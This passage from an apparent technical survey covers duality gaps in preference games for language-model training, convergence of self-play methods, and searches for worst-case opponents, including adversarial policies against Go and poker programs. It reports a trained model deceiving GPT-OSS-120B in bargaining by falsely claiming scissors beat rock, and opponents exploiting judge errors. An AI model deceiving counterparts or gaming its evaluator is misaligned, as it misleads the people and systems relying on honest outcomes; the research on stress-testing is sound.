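In a small game, β can be set low enough that the two gaps nearly agree. If the reference policy is uniform over n responses, the penalty adds at most β log n to the bound. Zhou and colleagues use a uniform reference policy and set β = ε / (4 log n) to show that their method can bring the duality gap of the plain game down to ε. With three responses and ε = 0.1, β is about 0.023.

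Text has far more possible responses. There are 100,000^200 sequences of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, so log n is about 2,300 and β would have to be about 0.00001. The reference policy would also have to sample tokens uniformly at random. Zhou and colleagues note that sampling uniformly from all responses is impractical for language models because most samples would be meaningless.

Any particular long response is very unlikely under an ordinary reference model, even if the response is sensible. A 200-token response with an average log-probability of −1 nat per token has a total log-probability of −200 nats, so at β = 0.01 it adds 0.01 × 200 = 2 to the bound. A response can beat π by at most 0.5, so the bound is uninformative for this response unless π has moved more than 150 nats from the reference. For this response, the added term falls below 0.5 only when β is below 0.0025.

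This is not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose the reference policy gives a response z with a log-probability of −200 nats, z beats every other response with certainty, and all the other responses tie with one another. The reference policy's plain gap is then 0.5, because an opponent that always gives z wins practically every time. But at β = 0.01 that opponent gains 0.5 in win rate and pays 2. The log-average formula gives

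gap_β = 0.01 × log(1 + e^(50 − 200)),

which is less than 10^−67. The penalised equilibrium is no better protected. It multiplies the probability of z by about e^50, which still leaves a log-probability of −150 nats, so it would never produce z in practice. At β = 0.001, the same reference policy has a regularised gap of 0.3.

### When to measure the penalised game

The penalty is useful when z is a string of nonsense that the judge overrates, because it keeps out a response whose win rate reflects an error in the judge. But if z is an unusually good proof that the reference model would almost never produce, readers would prefer it, and the regularised gap hides a weakness in the policy. The formula treats the two cases alike because it depends only on z's win rate and its probability under the reference policy.

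The regularised gap is the natural measure of whether training has reached its target equilibrium. If a method aims for the equilibrium at β = 0.1, its plain gap will not reach zero even when training succeeds. In the running example, that equilibrium loses 52.2% of comparisons to an opponent that always plays A. Judging the method by its plain gap would mix training errors with the effect of choosing that β.

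The penalised game also makes sense when the judge is reliable only near the reference policy. It could represent competitors who start from the same model and have good reason to stay close to it.

The plain gap is usually more relevant for comparing products, because a user's preference for a rival's answer doesn't depend on how far the rival is from another product's reference model. The rival may have started from a different model, under which the winning response is common. A small regularised gap at β = 0.01 would then give little protection against that rival, even with a perfect judge.

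Neither gap shows how losses vary around the average. Horwitz and colleagues point out that a response that some people strongly prefer and others strongly dislike can have the same expected win rate as one that is broadly acceptable. They keep the KL penalty but replace the average win rate with measures that give more weight to bad outcomes. Their game still has a single equilibrium, but a policy's gap in that game would be a different quantity from either of the other two.

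Some rare responses count in the penalised game but are hard to find. An opponent that always gives y can gain at most 0.5 in win rate against the reference policy, so its gain can exceed the penalty only if π_ref(y) is above e^(−1/(2β)). At β = 0.01 that threshold is about 2 × 10^−22, far too low for ordinary sampling to find a response near it. Nan and colleagues show that this can make training fail. In a game they construct, the method from *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, which learns from responses that its own policies produce, keeps a regularised duality gap above a fixed constant unless the number of samples it collects grows exponentially with 1/β. By their formula, at β = 0.01 the method would fail with at least 90% probability if it collected fewer than about 1.8 billion samples.

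## Computing the gap exactly in small games, and testing training methods with it

When each prompt has a short list of possible responses, one matrix multiplication gives the exact gap. Researchers therefore test training methods on small artificial games, where they can plot the gap after every step.

### From a preference matrix to a gap

A prompt has n responses, numbered from 1 to n. The preference matrix M is n × n, and its entry M_ij is the probability that response i beats response j. The policy π is a column vector of n probabilities, one for each response. Computing the gap exactly takes three steps.

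1. Fill in M. Every diagonal entry is one half and M_ji = 1 − M_ij, so the judge only has to compare n(n − 1)/2 pairs.
2. Multiply M by π. Entry i of the result, Σ_j M_ij π_j, is the win rate of response i against π.
3. Take the largest entry and subtract one half.

In the running example, suppose π plays A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The multiplication gives win rates of 0.55 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, so the gap is 0.05. With several prompts, each prompt has its own matrix, and the overall gap is the average of the gaps for each prompt. Chen and colleagues first subtract one half from every entry of the matrix, so their duality gap is twice the largest entry of the product.

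For 100 responses, the judge must provide 4,950 probabilities, and computing the gap for each policy then takes 10,000 multiplications. Getting the probabilities takes most of the computation, but the same matrix can be reused for every policy. The log-average formula also gives the regularised gap from the win rates in step 2.

### Finding the equilibrium with a linear program

The matrix also makes it possible to find an equilibrium policy without any training. A linear program minimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Here the unknowns are the n probabilities and a number t:

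minimise t, subject to
Σ_j M_ij π_j ≤ t for every response i,
Σ_j π_j = 1, and π_j ≥ 0 for every j.

The first constraint ensures that no response beats π more than a fraction t of the time. The smallest possible t is therefore the smallest gap plus one half. Every preference game has an equilibrium, so this minimum is always t = 1/2, and the π that achieves it is an equilibrium policy. Standard software can solve such programs with thousands of unknowns.

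Because we know in advance that the best t is one half, we can fix it there and use the program to optimise something else, such as maximising the smallest of the n probabilities. If this maximum is above zero, the game has a full-support equilibrium, meaning one that gives every response with positive probability. Some convergence theorems apply only to such games. In the running example the maximum is 1/6. It would be zero if we added a response that lost to all the others.

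The KL penalty is not linear, so this program does not solve the penalised game. But the regularised gap is a convex function of the policy, so general convex optimisation methods can find its minimum.

Both approaches need the whole matrix. Training methods can work from sampled comparisons, so they are the only option for text. Researchers can check these methods against a known answer in small games.

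### Why plain self-play circles the equilibrium

In self-play, a policy competes against itself and shifts probability towards the responses that do best. One standard version, multiplicative weights, uses the update

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp( η P(y ≻ π_t) ),

where η is the step size. Taking logarithms shows how each step changes the divergence of any fixed policy μ from the current one:

KL(μ, π_{t+1}) = KL(μ, π_t) − η [ P(μ ≻ π_t) − 1/2 ] + r_t.

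The remainder r_t always lies between 0 and η²/8. This equation explains why the final policy fails and the average succeeds.

First let μ be a full-support equilibrium. Every response scores exactly one half against μ, so the bracket is zero and the divergence can never fall. In the running example, the equilibrium's divergence from the uniform policy is 0.087 nats. One step from the uniform policy with η = 1 raises the divergence to 0.088, although the gap falls from 0.067 to 0.064. Later steps cannot reduce the divergence, so the policy circles the equilibrium and its gap never approaches zero.

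Now let μ be the policy that always gives one response y, and start training from the uniform policy. Adding the equation over T steps gives a limit on how well y does against π̄, the average of the T policies:

P(y ≻ π̄) − 1/2 ≤ log n / (ηT) + η/8.

This holds for every y, so the right side also bounds the gap of π̄. With the best choice of η, the bound is √(log n / (2T)). Guaranteeing a gap of ε therefore takes log n / (2ε²) steps, or about 11,500 for ten responses and a gap of 0.01.

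Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that standard deep reinforcement learning methods converge poorly even in Kuhn poker, a two-player game with a three-card deck. They measure convergence by the duality gap of the final policy, or last iterate.

For a language model, using the average policy means keeping every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from during training) and choosing one at random for each reply. Zhou and colleagues object to having to store and run all these models. All the checkpoints do have to be stored, but each reply requires running only the chosen one. Averaging the checkpoints' weights would avoid the storage, but it generally produces a different policy, and the theorem does not apply to that policy.

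### Making the last policy converge

A KL penalty is one way to stop the circling. In the penalised game, the self-play step moves the policy's log-probabilities a fraction ηβ of the way towards those of its best response. The penalty keeps pulling the policy towards the reference, which damps the circling.

The extragradient method of Zhou and colleagues takes this step twice. It takes a trial step, computes the win rates against the resulting policy, then returns to the original policy and takes the real step using those win rates. Each update therefore responds to a prediction of the opponent's next policy. Optimistic methods get a similar effect with less computation by using the previous step's win rates as a forecast.

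Wang and colleagues solve the penalised game, make its solution the new reference policy, and repeat. They prove that each round brings the policy closer, in KL divergence, to the equilibria of the original game, until it reaches one. According to Tiapkin and colleagues, a related 2024 method called COMAL also solves a series of penalised games and updates the reference after each.

Papers compare these methods by how many steps they need to guarantee a duality gap of ε in the original game. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, except where the rate is purely logarithmic.

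| Method | Steps | Policy that the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 1/ε² | Average |
| Optimistic mirror descent (ONPO) | 1/ε | Average |
| Extragradient (EGPO) | 1/ε | Last |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU) | log(1/ε), after a burn-in | Last |

For the moving-reference method, Zhou and colleagues list only eventual convergence, while Chen and colleagues list a rate of 1/ε².

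The extragradient method has a better rate than plain self-play, but its bound on the number of steps can be larger. With ten responses and a target gap of 0.01, the constants in its proof give a bound of about 160,000 steps, each with two matrix multiplications, compared with 11,500 steps for plain self-play. The extragradient bound is smaller only for gaps below about 0.0005. Actual runs of either method may be much faster than these bounds. At ordinary accuracies, the advantage of the extragradient method is that its guarantee covers a single policy.

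The logarithmic rate in the last row is called linear convergence. After the burn-in, the bound on the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Chen and colleagues proved linear convergence in December 2025 for games with a full-support equilibrium. An earlier theorem assumed a unique equilibrium instead, and its burn-in bound grew exponentially with 1/p, where p is the smallest nonzero probability in the equilibrium. For ten equally likely responses, that bound contains a factor of 10^40. The new bound has a factor of 1/p^6 instead, which is one million for the same ten responses. For 100 responses it is at least a trillion, because p cannot exceed 1/100. Chen and colleagues say they do not believe their bounds are tight.

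The full-support condition is also restrictive, because it requires every response to score exactly one half against the equilibrium. If the number of responses is even and the preference probabilities are independent random numbers, the condition holds with probability zero.

### What the small games show

Three of the papers use the exact gap to compare methods, but they build their games differently.

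| | Zhou and colleagues | Tiapkin and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 10 or 100 | 100 | 10 or 100 |
| Preferences | Independent and uniformly random | Random, with a cyclic structure that varies by context | Random, usually with a planted full-support equilibrium |
| β | 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 for methods with a penalty |
| Measure | Regularised duality gap | Regularised gap | Duality gap of the original game |

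Zhou and colleagues begin with ten responses, exact win rates, and policies that store a separate number for each response. With the extragradient method, the gap falls in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as their theorem predicts. Ordinary self-play with the penalty does about as well when β is large. Nash-MD, the method from the original paper on Nash learning, plays each step against a blend of the current and reference policies. Its gap also falls in a straight line but levels off above zero, in agreement with its own theorem. A version that takes a single gradient step at a time converges only when β is large.

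Another self-play variant draws its training pairs from the current policy instead of uniformly. Its curve never becomes a straight line, probably because rare responses seldom appear in the training pairs, so their probabilities adjust slowly.

The step sizes vary with β, so the speeds at different penalties are not comparable. Zhou and colleagues use η = 0.1 at β = 0.1, η = 0.02 at β = 0.01, and η = 0.0002 at β = 0.001. With these values, the factor 1 − ηβ in their theorem shrinks the bound by 1%, 0.02% and 0.00002% per step. The step size of 0.1 is about twice the largest that the theorem allows for ten responses, which suggests that the limit is conservative.

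Chen and colleagues measure the gap in the original game instead. In their games with ten responses, optimistic multiplicative weights converges linearly every time, while the penalised methods level off at a value that depends on β. They object to this bias, but it is small here. With ten responses, a uniform reference and β = 0.001, the penalised equilibrium has a gap of at most 0.0023 in the original game, so it loses at most 50.23% of comparisons to any opponent.

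Chen and colleagues also report that three methods, including optimistic mirror descent, fail to converge. Optimistic mirror descent has the same exact update as optimistic multiplicative weights, but the implementation differs. The failing methods treat each update as a separate optimisation problem, and Chen and colleagues gave them at most ten gradient steps to solve it. They suggest that ten may be too few, but these methods already took three to ten times as long to run as the others. The failure is therefore evidence about this implementation and not about the underlying method.

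Tiapkin and colleagues train a neural network to play many related games. The network receives a random 2 × 2 matrix, called the context, which determines the preferences among 100 responses. Each response has two fixed vectors of two numbers. To compare two responses, the matrix combines the first vector of one with the second vector of the other to give a score. Swapping the responses gives a second score, and the preference probability depends on the difference between the two. The resulting preferences can contain cycles, and the best responses change with the context. The network has three layers with 128 hidden units, and each training batch contains 128 games. The gap can be computed exactly for any one context, but its average over all contexts has to be estimated from a sample.

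Nash Prox, the paper's own method, reaches a lower gap than the alternatives, averaged over 25 random seeds. It adds a second penalty, ten times as strong as the first, for departing from a slowly updated copy of the current policy. The gap sometimes rises during training for every other method, including the extragradient method, whose two steps were not enough to stabilise the network. Online DPO, which trains on fresh comparisons but is not designed to find the equilibrium, diverges.

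Tiapkin and colleagues take the rising gaps as evidence that self-play needs a sufficiently strong penalty to converge. However, in their appendix, the gap rises at times for all three methods they run on rock-paper-scissors, including Nash Prox. These runs use β = 0.01 and a reference policy of (11/18, 1/3, 1/18), against which two of the three moves win 64% of the time. The extragradient method is more effective early on, and Nash Prox is more effective later. A temporary rise does not rule out convergence, because a policy can approach the equilibrium in KL divergence while its gap goes up. Chen and colleagues also see noisy gaps in runs that converge, and recommend analysing the divergence as well.

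In each of these papers, the researchers chose the games and measures, and their own method does best or among the best. The tests are good for identifying methods that fail even with ten responses, but they are much weaker evidence about which of the remaining methods would do best on a language model.

### The moving best response

Minimising the gap directly is difficult because the best response in its definition changes with the policy. A step that improves the policy against the current opponent can therefore still raise the gap.

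Tiapkin and colleagues bound the damage. The amount that this shift can add to the regularised gap in one step is at most proportional to

(distance that the policy moves) × √(gap / β).

The square root comes from the KL identity, in which the gap equals β times the policy's divergence from its best response. For the same movement and gap, β = 0.01 allows ten times as much damage as β = 1.

Noise makes this worse, because when a method estimates its update from sampled comparisons, part of each step is random. A step of size γ reduces the gap by an amount proportional to γ × gap, but the random part can increase it by up to an amount proportional to γ × noise × √gap. Both amounts are proportional to γ, so taking smaller steps doesn't change which is larger. Once √gap is about as small as the noise, the bound no longer guarantees progress.

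Tiapkin and colleagues keep the gap falling by increasing the batch size in proportion to the step number, which reduces the noise. In the simplest setting, reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of 1/ε updates but 1/ε² comparisons. When the policy must handle many contexts, their general bounds rise to 1/ε² updates and 1/ε⁴ comparisons. These are upper bounds, and random movements in opposite directions may partly cancel, so the argument does not prove that batches have to grow.

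Noise does not change the rate in the extragradient theorem, but it makes the bound on the duality gap level off at a height proportional to the variance of the noise. For ten responses at β = 0.1 and the largest permitted step size, lowering that level to 0.02 would take about 3.5 million comparisons per response for each estimate of the win rates. In their simulations with noise, Zhou and colleagues use 100 samples per update. At β = 0.01, they also reduce the step size from 0.02 to 0.0002.

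### Why the rates do not carry over to text

The extragradient theorem requires a step size of at most 1/(β + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible responses. For ten responses, the limit is about 0.05. For sequences of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, n is 10^1000, so the permitted step is too small to have any effect.

The bound for plain self-play seems more promising because it grows only with log n. For the same sequences, 11.5 million steps would guarantee a gap of 0.01. But each step requires the win rate of every possible response, and the result would be an average of 11.5 million policies.

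Optimistic multiplicative weights has a different problem. The theorem of Chen and colleagues requires a full-support equilibrium, however long the burn-in. If a game includes a nonsense string that loses to every other response, that string has zero probability in every equilibrium, so the game has no full-support equilibrium and the theorem does not apply.

The theorems for the extragradient method and optimistic multiplicative weights also assume that each response's probability can change separately. In a neural network, changing the weights to make one response more likely changes the probabilities of many others. Tiapkin and colleagues analyse such policies, but they have to assume that a large gap always produces a large enough gradient, up to an approximation error. Small networks can in theory satisfy the conditions for this assumption, but nobody has verified those conditions for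 a language model.

Moving to text also changes the algorithms. The extragradient update requires pairs of responses sampled uniformly from all possible responses. Zhou and colleagues approximate this by sampling from the current model at a temperature of 2, restricted to the ten most likely tokens at each position, but their theorem does not cover this approximation. Tiapkin and colleagues left the extragradient method and Nash-MD out of their language-model experiments because they estimated that the existing implementations would need about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration. Chen and colleagues lacked the resources to test their method on a language model.

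## Searching for the worst-case opponent of a language model

Nobody can compute the exact gap of a language model, because that would mean checking every possible response. Even a five-token response from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^25 possible forms. A judge making a million comparisons per second would need about 300 billion years to compare each form with one response from the policy. No known rule makes it safe to skip most of them, since a weak opening may still have a winning continuation. An evaluator can only search for strong opponents and report how well the best one did.

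### What a found opponent proves

Any single opponent μ gives a lower bound on the gap:

gap(π) ≥ P(μ ≻ π) − 1/2.

If an opponent wins 58% of its comparisons against π, the gap is at least 0.08. An opponent that wins 45% doesn't raise the lower bound, because a copy of π already wins half. If a search finds no winning opponent, π may be close to an equilibrium policy, or the search may have been weak. Lower bounds also cannot rank two policies, because a policy with a bound of 0.05 may have a larger gap than one with a bound of 0.15 if its weakness is harder to find.

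An evaluator can combine several searches by taking the best opponent found at each prompt and averaging the win rates across prompts. The bound applies to the true win rate of the chosen opponents. Measuring that rate requires fresh comparisons, because the opponent that scores highest in a search usually does so partly by luck.

### The strongest of a pool

The search that takes the least compute picks the opponent from a pool of existing models. Each model in the pool and π answer the same set of prompts, and a judge compares each model's answers with π's. The highest win rate against π, minus one half, is the gap within the pool. With 20 models and 500 prompts, this takes 10,000 comparisons and no training.

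This search can miss the worst-case opponent because developers build models to answer well in general, not to beat π. In the running example, suppose π always plays A and the pool contains the uniform policy and the equilibrium policy. Against π, the uniform policy wins 43% of the time and the equilibrium policy wins 50%, so the search finds no gap, even though always playing C would win 60%.

An equilibrium policy is hard to exploit, but it doesn't necessarily take full advantage of an opponent's mistakes. *Approximate exploitability*, by Finbarr Timbers and colleagues, gives an example from Leduc poker, a small version of poker. A nearly unexploitable agent played a highly exploitable one and won only about 30% of what a best response would have won. Adding excellent models to a pool of opponents may therefore reveal little about π's worst case.

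### The best of N samples

A search can also build an opponent for π one prompt at a time. It needs a model to propose candidate responses. This model, called the sampler here, can be the reference policy, π itself or any other model.

1. Draw N candidate responses to the prompt from the sampler.
2. Draw a set of responses from π, and have the judge compare every candidate with all of them.
3. Keep the candidate with the highest average win rate.
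4. Measure that candidate's win rate again on new responses from π.

With 64 candidates and 32 responses from π, steps 1 to 3 take 2,048 comparisons per prompt, or about a million for 500 prompts.

The search fails when winning responses are too rare to appear among the candidates. Suppose the responses that clearly beat π have a combined probability of 1 in 10,000 under the sampler. The chance that N draws include at least one is 1 − 0.9999^N, which is 0.6% for N = 64. Raising it to 95% takes about 30,000 draws. With 32 comparisons per candidate, that is almost a million comparisons for one prompt.

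KL divergence gives another measure of how far the search reaches. Rank the sampler's responses by their win rate against π, and let v be the fraction of them that a given response outranks. For a single draw, v is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, its density is N v^(N−1), and the average of log v is −1/N. The divergence of best-of-N from the sampler is then

∫ N v^(N−1) log( N v^(N−1) ) dv = log N − (N − 1)/N,

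where the integral runs from 0 to 1. This calculation treats v as continuous. For a finite list of responses the result is an upper bound, which follows from inequalities in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024). For N = 64 it is about 3.2 nats. Each doubling of N adds roughly 0.7 nats, so moving 20 nats from the sampler would take more than a billion draws.

These figures describe an opponent that repeats the whole search for every reply. An opponent that stores the winning response and always gives it diverges much more from the sampler. If the sampler gives that response a log-probability of −200, the divergence is 200 nats. This difference does not affect the plain gap, which ignores divergence. But if the sampler is the reference policy and β = 0.01, the divergence penalty is at most 0.03 for the opponent that repeats the search and 2 for the one that stores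 the response.

### Reweighting the reference model's samples

In the penalised game, the best response to π is the reference policy reweighted by exp(P(y ≻ π)/β). The normalising factor is a sum over every possible text, and samples can approximate this sum.

1. Draw N responses from the reference policy.
2. Estimate the win rate w_i of each response against π, as in best-of-N.
3. Give each response the weight exp(w_i/β), and divide the weights by their total.
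4. Let the opponent pick one of the N responses with these probabilities.

The log-average formula can use the same win rates to estimate the regularised gap directly. This requires as many comparisons as best-of-N. The KL term also requires the probabilities that π and the reference policy assign to π's responses, so it cannot be computed this way if either model is available only through an interface that hides its probabilities.

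Rare responses also make this estimate inaccurate. Suppose π is the reference policy and β = 0.05. Responses with a combined probability of 1 in 10,000 beat π 90% of the time, and all the others tie with it. The log-average formula gives a regularised gap of 0.013. With 64 samples and exact win rates, the estimate is zero 99.4% of the time. If one of the rare responses appears, the estimate jumps to 0.19. The average estimate over many repetitions is only about 0.001, because the logarithm shrinks the occasional high value. Errors in the estimated win rates instead bias the estimate upward, because the exponential magnifies them.

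At small β, the response with the highest win rate takes nearly all the weight, and the method turns into best-of-N.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, avoid the normalising factor by comparing pairs of responses. If ν is the best response to π, then

log[ ν(y) / ν(y') ] = log[ π_ref(y) / π_ref(y') ] + [ P(y ≻ π) − P(y' ≻ π) ] / β,

because the factor cancels. They use an equation of this form to train a policy towards its next update. An evaluator could use it to train an opponent towards ν instead. The trained opponent could write new responses, although nothing would guarantee that it followed the formula on texts unlike those in its training pairs.

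### What the sampler has to cover

Hosseini and colleagues express the problem of rare responses as a condition on the reference policy. They define the coverage of a policy μ as the average of μ(y)/π_ref(y) over responses y drawn from μ, which equals Σ_y μ(y)²/π_ref(y). Universal coverage, C, is the highest coverage of any policy. Because coverage is convex in μ, a policy that always gives the same response attains this maximum, so C is one divided by the probability of the reference policy's rarest response.

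They prove that their method, which plays the equilibrium among N sampled responses, has a duality gap of at most 3εC if

N ≥ 4 C log(2/ε),

where ε is the judge's root-mean-square error on pairs of responses from the reference policy. The exploitability gap is then at most 1.5εC. The main difficulty in the proof is the one that an evaluator faces: the policy uses only sampled responses, but its worst-case opponent may use any response at all.

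If the rarest response has a probability of 1 in 10,000, guaranteeing a gap of 0.05 requires a judge error of about 0.000003 and 530,000 samples for each prompt. If some response has a log-probability of −200, the coverage coefficient C exceeds 10^86 and the guarantee is useless. Hosseini and colleagues also construct games in which no algorithm can guarantee a gap smaller than a constant multiple of εC, so a better proof would not remove the dependence on coverage.

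Universal coverage is demanding because the sampler must cover every response that could be useful to any opponent. To find the best response to one particular policy, the sampler only has to cover the responses that beat that policy. But the evaluator does not know in advance which responses those are, so cannot check whether the sampler covers them.

Sampling from the policy during training may not help. In the game that Nan and colleagues construct, a standard iterative method still has a large gap unless the number of samples grows exponentially with 1/β. An evaluator who drew candidates from a policy trained on too few samples would probably miss the same important responses and report much too small a gap.

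Nan and colleagues look for revealing opponents during training. In each round, they choose an explorer policy that exposes poorly covered parts of the game, and the judge compares its responses with those of earlier policies. They prove that this removes the exponential dependence on 1/β. For language models, they replace the explorer search with an approximation that needs less compute, which outperformed the methods they compared it with when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The explorer is meant to improve the training data, but an evaluator could use a similar idea to choose where to look for opponents.

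### Training an opponent

Reinforcement learning can find responses that the sampler rarely produces, because each update changes what the opponent writes next. Once π is frozen, the opponent faces a fixed environment. Any single-agent method can then approximate a best response, and that response's score is a lower bound on exploitability, as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains. For a language model, this requires a trainable starting model, samples from π, training prompts and a judge.

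1. Start the opponent as a copy of π or of the reference policy.
2. Draw responses from the opponent and from π for a batch of prompts.
3. Reward each of the opponent's responses according to how often it wins. To estimate the regularised gap, subtract the penalty for departing from the reference policy.
4. Update the opponent to make highly rewarded responses more likely, and return to step 2.
5. After training, measure the opponent's win rate on new prompts.

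A run of 1,000 updates, each with 128 prompts and eight responses per side, requires about a million responses from each model and at least a million comparisons. The evaluator has to repeat the run for every policy under test.

Training can fail because the opponent gets too little information from its losses. Many current methods learn from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. If the opponent wins 2% of the time and samples eight responses, all eight lose in 85% of cases, leaving no difference in reward to learn from. Starting the opponent as a copy of π helps, because a copy wins half its comparisons.

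A trained opponent can learn only from responses that it happens to write. Training works best when successive small changes, such as adding one more example to an explanation, each raise the win rate. A rare winning response with no partly successful versions leading up to it is almost as hard to find by training as by best-of-N. The opponent may also learn to exploit errors in the judge instead of weaknesses in π.

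Training several opponents gives some protection against an unlucky run. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which measures exploitability in games with large populations of agents, trains three opponents with different learning algorithms and reports the best result. The other two each found at least 94% as much value, so a poor run of any one algorithm would have changed the result little. All three could still have missed the same strategy.

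### Learned best responses in poker and Go

Games researchers have used opponents found by search for a decade, and their results show how much a lower bound on exploitability can depend on the search. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, studied two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has more than 10^160 decision points. Their method, local best response, has access to the frozen bot's strategy. It first treats every hand the bot could hold as equally likely. After each action by the bot, it updates these probabilities according to how often the bot would take that action with each hand. It then chooses its own action by looking one step ahead and assuming that nobody bets again.

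This simple search exposed large weaknesses. In the 2016 computer poker competition, the top three bots beat one another by less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-placed bots along with two older ones. With 97.5% confidence, each could lose more than 3,180 thousandths per hand to its worst-case opponent, while a bot that folded every hand would lose 750.

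The bound varied greatly with the actions the search could use and the betting rounds in which it used them. The table gives the search's winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. Hyperborean 2013 is one of the older bots. The other bot distinguishes every possible hand but considers only a few bet sizes.

| Actions available to the search | Rounds | Hyperborean 2013 | Bot with full card information |
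|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | All four | 1,048 | −424 |
| Fold, call, bet the pot or bet everything | Last two | 4,040 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes | All four | 619 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes | Last two | 5,062 | 2,403 |

Allowing 56 bet sizes from the start produced a much weaker opponent for Hyperborean than allowing them only in the last two rounds, because the search placed large bets before it had much information about the bot's hand. The search was more clearly misleading for the other bot. With four actions it lost 536, although an exact calculation with the same actions showed that a best response would win 90. With more bet sizes, the search won 2,403.

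*Approximate exploitability* replaced the poker-specific rules with a neural network and a tree search that try to beat one frozen agent. In small games where Timbers and colleagues could compute the exact exploitability, the trained opponent recovered between 86% and more than 99% of it. They also tested it in a larger poker game against simple strategies of known exploitability. The trained opponent recovered 69% of the possible gain against a player that always calls and 99% against one that acts at random, while local best response recovered 99% and 65% respectively. Since neither search was better against both players, there is good reason to run more than one.

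The trained search took a lot of computation. In Leduc poker it needed 150 seconds to do what an exact calculation did in 30 microseconds, and the experiments on large games used 68 specialised processors for a day. In chess, the opponent learned to beat an agent from early in training but not later versions, probably because it never won against them and so had nothing to learn from. In Go, it found a winning strategy that took advantage of how the computer rules score the final board.

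Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent against progressively stronger versions of KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, so that it could win some games early in training. Their first opponent used 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of games against it when KataGo did not search ahead. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early. It lost to human amateurs, so a ranking of Go players by strength would not have identified it as KataGo's most dangerous opponent.

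They then blocked this trick and trained a new opponent, which exploited a similarly large weakness by luring KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. The new opponent won all 1,048 games against the patched program when that program played without search. It also won 72% of games against the original program, even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three kinds of defence. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat every defence, mostly with other versions of the ring-shaped attack. An evaluator therefore has to search for new opponents after each change to a policy. Testing only against old ones could lead the evaluator to conclude that the gap has closed when a new opponent could still exploit the policy.

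### Frozen opponents in other games with language models

Some recent experiments involve language models but use games whose payoffs aren't preferences between texts. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network called Solly to play Liar's Poker, a bluffing game about the digits in the players' hidden hands. In the two-player game, Solly won 60% of 1,000 hands against GPT-4.1 and 55% against OpenAI's o3. It won only 44% against an opponent trained specifically to beat it, a weakness that testing against the two language models alone would not have revealed.

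In the three-player version, Dewey and colleagues froze two copies of Solly and trained the third player for a million steps. This opponent earned about 1.0 unit per round against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against later ones. Winning every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units per round. A network with layers four times as large did no better, which suggests that network size was not what limited the opponent's score. They still call the score a lower bound, since an ideal opponent might earn more.

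*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, in a bargaining game about splitting coins. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both propose how to divide the coins.

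After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Sometimes it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted. This result is an average over three runs, and a single run against GPT-5 nano showed a similar pattern. Opponents trained against the paper's own reciprocating agents instead learned to cooperate in eight runs.

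These results show that training a language model against a frozen one is practical, and that a much smaller model can find a larger one's weaknesses. They do not transfer directly to the exploitability gap. In this game, two cooperative models earn about 50 each, while a greedy model earns about 51 and its cooperative opponent about 18. The total is not constant, so the game has no value of one half to measure a loss against. The players also talk to each other, whereas in a preference game π never sees its opponent's response, so an opponent cannot win by misleading π.

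The search is much simpler in matching pennies, where two players each choose one of two sides, and one wants the choices to match while the other wants them to differ. For each prompt, *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) uses half of a model's replies to pick the opponent's best action, then tests that action on the other half. Across six models, this raised the opponent's payoff by 16% to 56% over its equilibrium level. When the models had access to a randomiser, the change ranged from −1.5% to 13.7%.

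Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest figure but may still have been exploitable, since the confidence bounds for an opponent that knew the model's exact choice probabilities ran from 0 to 14.3%. The analysis was also designed after the replies had been read, so it is better treated as exploratory. With only two actions, the remaining uncertainty comes from the limited number of replies, but with free text the evaluator also has to find the winning action.

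### The missing experiment in text preference games

There appears to be no published attempt to measure a language model's exploitability gap by freezing the model and training an opponent against it in a text preference game. The closest example is a baseline from Munos and colleagues, who trained a policy called BR (best response) against a fixed model that had received only supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). They then compared BR with policies from their Nash learning methods.

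Subtracting one half from BR's penalised payoff against the fixed model gives a lower bound on that model's regularised gap. But Munos and colleagues used BR as an alternative way to train a good policy. To measure the gap of one of their Nash policies, they would have had to freeze that policy and train another opponent against it.

Tiapkin and colleagues also kept the opponent fixed when they tuned their language-model experiments, choosing each method's settings by its win rate against the reference policy. This is a reasonable way to select a policy that improves on its starting point, but an opponent search should use the settings that produce the highest win rate against the policy under test.

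The missing experiment can be run with existing tools, since training against a fixed opponent is an ordinary reinforcement-learning task. It is harder to know how much of the gap the search has found. Poker researchers checked their searches on simple strategies with known weaknesses, and a similar check would work for text. An evaluator could replace π's answers to some prompts with ones that lose to a known response 80% of the time. If the search found opponents that won only 60% of the time on those prompts, it would have recovered a third of the known loss, measured from an even 50%, and a low score on the original policy would be weak evidence of a small gap.

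## Sampling error in the estimated gap

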